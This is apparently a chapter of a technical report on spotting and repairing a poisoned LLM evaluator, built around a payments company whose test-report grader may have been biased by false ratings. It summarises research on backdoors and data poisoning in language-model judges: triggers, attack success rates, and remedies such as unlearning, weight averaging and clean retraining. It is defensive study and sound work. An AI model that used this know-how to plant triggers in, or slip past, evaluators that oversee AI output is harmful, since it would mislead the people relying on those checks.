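Honest ratings can also teach an evaluator to prefer the wrong things. In a medical study, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 examples from data used to train popular reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time. A model trained on such ratings can develop a much stronger preference than the raters had.

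If the payments company finds that its evaluator favours long reports, it should therefore suspect ordinary bias first, particularly if the original model has the same preference. Ordinary length bias should appear across modules and report writers. A preference for length that appears only in reports about refunds is harder to explain as ordinary bias.

The company can show the same pairs to neutral people. If they also prefer the longer version, the evaluator may have learned something readers value, although these people may share its bias. If neither they nor the original model shows a preference, the company should look at who submitted the ratings that reward the feature. It has the most reason to suspect poisoning when the preference appeared after one update, most of those ratings came from a few people, and those people gain from it. The company can then re-rate a sample of the reports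 to check whether the original ratings lean in one direction.

None of these signs is conclusive. A narrow bias can come from honest ratings if, for example, the refund developers all learned the same reporting style from one manager and prefer it. Poisoning can also produce a broad bias, as when a vendor's friends reward its agent's usual style, or strengthen a bias that the original model already has, as in *BiasTrojan*.

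Sometimes no test of the evaluator can show whether it was poisoned. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger can't be distinguished from a natural feature. They added hats to pictures of cats in a training set, and the trained model then tended to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. But they could also make a model classify a picture of something else as a tennis ball by adding one to the picture, without changing the training data. The model had learned both associations in the same way.

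Every method of detecting backdoors therefore has to assume something. Some assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the model, others that the trigger is small or that poisoned examples make the model less accurate. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. Their method worked on a range of standard attacks on image classifiers. In test reports, though, a feature can be strong because it is rare. One honest rating can change the evaluator's scores for a module with only four other ratings, so the method might flag the gift-card team's genuine ratings.

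Suppose honest developers like reports that end with a reassuring summary, and friends of the vendor submit false ratings that reward the same summaries. An evaluator trained on both could be identical to one trained on a slightly larger number of honest ratings, in which case the company couldn't distinguish them with any set of test reports. It would need evidence about the raters, such as messages, payments or ratings that contradict the logs. The company needs that evidence before it accuses anyone, but it can address the bias without it, because an evaluator that passes bad reports for their reassuring endings is unfit for the release gate whatever the cause.

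## Repairing a poisoned evaluator

When tests show that the evaluator passes bad reports, the payments company should first remove it from the release gate and restore the last trusted version. The company can then trace and remove the suspect ratings, retrain the evaluator, test the new version, and re-grade the reports that the poisoned one passed. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, so the order is based on how much harm a delay would cause at each step.

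### Taking the evaluator off the gate

The company should have people read the reports themselves even before it knows who submitted the false ratings, because tracing them can take weeks. If it makes 20 builds a day and each report takes nine minutes to read, this takes three hours a day, or 30 hours over two working weeks. That is acceptable even for a false alarm.

It probably wouldn't work to keep using the evaluator and hold back only the reports that seem to contain a trigger, even though this would be easier. Tong and colleagues tried three detectors on their poisoned judge. One looked for words that make a text less predictable. It flagged 94% of the answers containing the rare-word trigger, but also 83% of those without it. Another looked for words that cause abrupt changes inside the judge, and missed the rare word every time. The third used a larger model to look for feedback that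 didn't fit the score, and flagged answers without a trigger about three times as often as answers with one.

The company should copy the ratings, the evaluator and the logs before it deletes anything, or the clean-up will destroy the evidence. It should also stop new ratings from reaching the evaluator.

The last trusted version is the latest one from before the first suspect rating, even if the first alarm came months later. Suppose the company retrains on the first of each month, the alarm comes on 10 June, and the earliest suspect rating dates from 12 March. The company then has to go back to the version of 1 March, and further if it later finds a suspect rating from January. It has to restore the prompt, the stored examples and the calibration function along with the weights. The old version may misjudge reports on newer features, so it should pass the usual tests before the company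 uses it to decide releases again.

If no version is trustworthy, the company can use the original model with written instructions and no ratings. If the evaluator was trained with LoRA, the company can recover the original model just by detaching the added weights.

### The records that make repair possible

For every rating, the company needs to record who gave it, when, and for which version of the report. The report version matters because the agent may correct a report after a complaint, and a good rating of the corrected text would look false if the log kept only the first draft. If the rating is used to correct or calibrate an evaluator's score, the company also needs to record which version of the evaluator produced the score, since a correction to one version may not suit the next.

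The company needs to record which ratings each evaluator version learned from. For every verdict, it also needs to record the evaluator version, the uncorrected score and any examples in the prompt. It can then trace a suspect rater's ratings to the evaluator versions that used them, and from those versions to the releases.

| How ratings reach the evaluator | How to remove a false one | When the change takes effect | Past verdicts to check |
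|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Delete the example | With the next report | Those whose prompt contained it |
| Guidelines distilled from explanations | Delete the explanation and the guideline | With the next report | All since the guideline appeared |
| Calibration | Delete the anchor and refit | After the refit | All since the last clean fit |
| Fine-tuning | Remove the rating and retrain | After a new training run | All since the first version trained on it |

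The damage from the gift-card team's three false ratings is easy to repair. The company deletes the ratings, searches the log for prompts that contained them, and re-grades the reports that were graded with those prompts. Repair is nearly as easy when false ratings are used for calibration, because the company can recalculate every past grade from the uncorrected scores. But if the evaluator was fine-tuned on false ratings, the company can't tell which verdicts they changed.

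### Retraining when some false ratings stay hidden

Retraining a small evaluator takes little compute. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a judge on 100,000 records in about five hours on four GPUs. If the time grows in proportion to the data, 10,000 ratings would take about half an hour on the same hardware.

This weakens the case for machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Pawelczyk et al. (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, concluded that such methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested them on image classifiers whose owners knew which records were poisoned, and still found that results varied greatly with the type of attack.

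Finding all the false ratings is harder. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) manipulated part of the training data of image classifiers, usually 1%, then removed some of the manipulated images and retrained the classifiers. Removing 80% of the manipulated images did not eliminate the harm.

Judging by the frequency matcher, the refund team's attack would be easier to undo. If the company removes 80 of the team's 100 false ratings, 20 remain beside the 100 genuine ones, and approval of refund reports falls from 65% to 42%, because honest ratings of refund reports offset the remaining false ones. The same clean-up would not work against a trigger that no honest report contains, because no honest ratings would offset the false ones that remain.

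Once the company knows which module is affected, it can set aside all 200 ratings of refund reports without finding out which are false. It can have neutral people rate the same reports again, which takes 30 hours, and then retrain the evaluator on the new ratings and the rest of the file. This also removes the honest refund developers' judgments, but they can explain them to the new raters in comments. The method fails if the attack targets a turn of phrase that nobody has identified.

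Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method that weakens the weights that matter most to the known false records, seems suited to that case. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, it removed a backdoor triggered by a small white patch, even when they had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. It also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced that kind of accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41% on average. But the original method failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of two classes, such as cats and dogs, without altering any image. False ratings are more like swapped labels than like the backdoor, so a company has little reason to rely on this method yet.

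### Three remedies tested on a poisoned judge

Tong and colleagues tested three remedies that don't require knowing the trigger or the false records. The first put five worked examples, with reasons for each score, in the judge's prompt. The second continued fine-tuning on clean data, in the hope that the judge would forget the backdoor. The third averaged the weights of two fine-tuned judges. All the tests used the rare word and the same 80 prompts as the main experiment.

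| Access | Remedy | Mean score | Attack success rate | Clean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poisoning | None | 2.33 | 1.25% | 55.0% |
| Web poisoning | Examples in the prompt | 3.24 | 12.5% | 41.25% |
| Web poisoning | Further training | 2.46 | 2.5% | 41.2% |
| Web poisoning | Averaging | 2.38 | 1.25% | 35.0% |
| Malicious annotator | None | 2.96 | 25.0% | 46.2% |
| Malicious annotator | Examples in the prompt | 1.59 | 0% | 50.0% |
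| Malicious annotator | Further training | 1.49 | 0% | 36.2% |
| Malicious annotator | Averaging | 1.60 | 0% | 42.5% |
| Full access | None | 4.90 | 93.8% | 45.0% |
| Full access | Examples in the prompt | 4.65 | 75.0% | 25.0% |
| Full access | Further training | 2.79 | 6.25% | 35.0% |
| Full access | Averaging | 1.62 | 0% | 53.8% |

All three remedies removed most of the inflation caused by the annotator's attack. That is encouraging for anyone worried about dishonest raters, but the rare word was a fairly weak trigger for the annotator. The comparison left out the style trigger, which most needed a remedy because it raised the annotator's mean score from 1.35 before the attack to 4.62.

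With full access, averaging did clearly better than further training or worked examples, and worked examples barely helped. The success rate counts only scores of 5, so it makes further training look more effective than it was. The mean score was 1.51 before the attack and 2.79 after further training, so the judge still gave more than a third of the extra points that the attack had added.

No remedy worked against web poisoning. Averaging left the inflated mean unchanged, and worked examples raised it by almost a point. Tong and colleagues don't explain why. The success rate had little to measure, because the attack had produced hardly any top scores even before any remedy.

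With 80 answers, a result of 0% is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.7% (at 95% confidence). Clean agreement rose from 45.0% to 53.8% after averaging, but this is a difference of seven answers and could be chance.

Averaging worked much less well on judges that compare two answers. With full access, it cut the attacker's win rate from 95.0% to 58.8%. The rate was 22.5% before the attack, so averaging removed only half of the increase. At the web-poisoning level, the win rate rose from 31.2% to 46.2%. These figures are in an appendix, while the abstract says averaging reduces the success rate to near 0%.

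In the same appendix, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the fully poisoned pairwise judge's clean agreement from 53.8% to 85.0%, higher than before the attack, but the attacker still won 93.8% of comparisons. A company that checked only agreement would have wrongly concluded that the judge was repaired.

### Why averaging weakens a backdoor

Averaging combines two models by taking the mean of each pair of corresponding weights. Both models must have started from the same original. Tong and colleagues' intuition is that the two models store their backdoors in different weights because training is partly random, so averaging weakens both backdoors.

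Averaging a poisoned evaluator's weights with another model's can weaken a backdoor, unless both models have the same backdoor in the same weights. Suppose a backdoor needs two weights in a row. The first responds to the trigger, the second turns that response into a higher score, and the effect is their product. If both weights are 2, the trigger adds 2 × 2 = 4 to the score. Averaging with a clean model, in which both weights are 0, halves each weight, so the trigger adds only 1 × 1 = 1. If the second model has an equally strong backdoor in different weights, each backdoor contributes 1 and the trigger adds 2. If both backdoors are in the same weights, the averaged weights are still 2 and the trigger still adds 4.

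The models keep most of their ability to judge because they learned it in much the same way. Averaging preserves what two models have in common, which can include a false rule.

Tong and colleagues averaged two poisoned judges, one trained to score single answers and the other to compare two. That difference may have helped keep their backdoors different. If the payments company trained two evaluators for the same task on the same file, both could learn to pass refund reports in much the same way. *BadJudge* doesn't test this case or a trigger as common as a module's name.

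It would be better to average with the last trusted version, or with a model trained only on neutral people's ratings. Averaging with either also halves whatever the newer evaluator has correctly learned since, and a strong backdoor could survive in a weaker form. If the company can clean the ratings file, retraining on it is better. Averaging makes more sense when the company has found a bias but can't trace it to particular ratings, as long as it has access to the weights.

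### Further training on clean ratings

If a company keeps training its evaluator on honest ratings, the bias may fade only partly. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70% of their effectiveness over several rounds of clean fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger. Clean training weakened the backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned text.

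*BiasTrojan*, which strengthened a judge's existing bias toward authority and majority opinion, reports even less encouraging results. The biases persisted through what the paper calls "massive continual post-training". This may be consistent with the results of *BadJudge*. A rare word has no meaning for a judge apart from the backdoor, so the judge can forget it without losing anything useful. An appeal to a senior engineer's opinion is common in ordinary text and often accompanies good work, so clean data may keep reinforcing the bias. A preference for reassuring test reports would probably behave more like the bias toward authority.

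The content of the clean data therefore matters more than its quantity. Souly and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean examples in a single fine-tuning run. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the attack's success, but nearly all the added examples were ordinary requests unrelated to the backdoor. Thousands of honest ratings of login reports would likewise do little to correct a bias in how an evaluator rates refund reports.

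*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* proposes training on examples chosen to separate quality from a misleading cue. For the refund module, neutral people could rate equal numbers of good and bad reports, so that the module's name no longer predicts the grade. To correct a preference for reassuring endings, the company could add the same ending to good and bad reports and leave their trusted grades unchanged. The company must know what the bias is, so this method suits biases that a paired test has already found.

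Repeating old ratings during further training is a common way to keep a model from forgetting its skills. If the company does this, it should leave out the suspect ratings.

### Rewriting the reports before retraining

The company could instead retrain on rewritten reports, as Halloran and Bhatt did with chatbot data. This might remove a trigger that nobody has identified. In their tests, attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time on average with rewriting, compared with 49.0% for the best of the other kinds of defence, which filters words as the model writes. Filtering also made the whole process take seven times as long.

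Tong and colleagues reject any defence that changes the text an evaluator reads. People use LLM judges partly for their sensitivity to style, and paraphrasing can unfairly alter an honest writer's work. The objection is strongest when the company rewrites reports during grading, because a careless report could then get the same grade as a tidy one. Halloran and Bhatt rewrite only the training data, so every writer would still be graded on the original text, but the old ratings in that data might no longer fit the polished text.

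In one of Halloran and Bhatt's tests, a simpler form of rewriting raised a model's average benchmark score by 8.1 points. That is welcome for a chatbot, but it gives some reason for concern about an evaluator, because it suggests that rewriting can change the quality that people rated.

Rewriting would damage a score for textuality (writing quality), but it should do less harm to a score for adequacy (coverage), as long as the rewriter doesn't drop or invent test cases. The company could therefore rewrite the data for a coverage evaluator but not for a writing evaluator, though neither paper tested this.

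### Re-grading the reports it passed

A repaired evaluator protects future releases, but some bad reports have already passed. In the example with the alarm on 10 June, the first version trained on false ratings went into use on 1 April. At 20 builds a day, it graded about 1,000 reports. If it passed 500, about ten of them concern refunds, and people can read those in an hour and a half. Once the new evaluator has passed the tests for a trained evaluator, it can re-grade the other 490, and people can read the ones that now fall below the threshold. Even if it wrongly failed 15% of the 490, reading them would take about 11 hours.

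If a report fails when it is re-graded, the company released that build on poor evidence, though the build itself may have been fine. Testers should examine the current refund module rather than each old build, because a defect missed in April may still be in the product. If the module handles customers' money, they should start before the re-grading is finished.

If the attackers tried to lower grades, the company has to re-grade the failed reports too. It may owe an outside tester payment for a report that the evaluator wrongly rejected. The company should also repeat any vendor comparison that relied on the poisoned grades. A report-writing agent trained on those grades needs its own repair.
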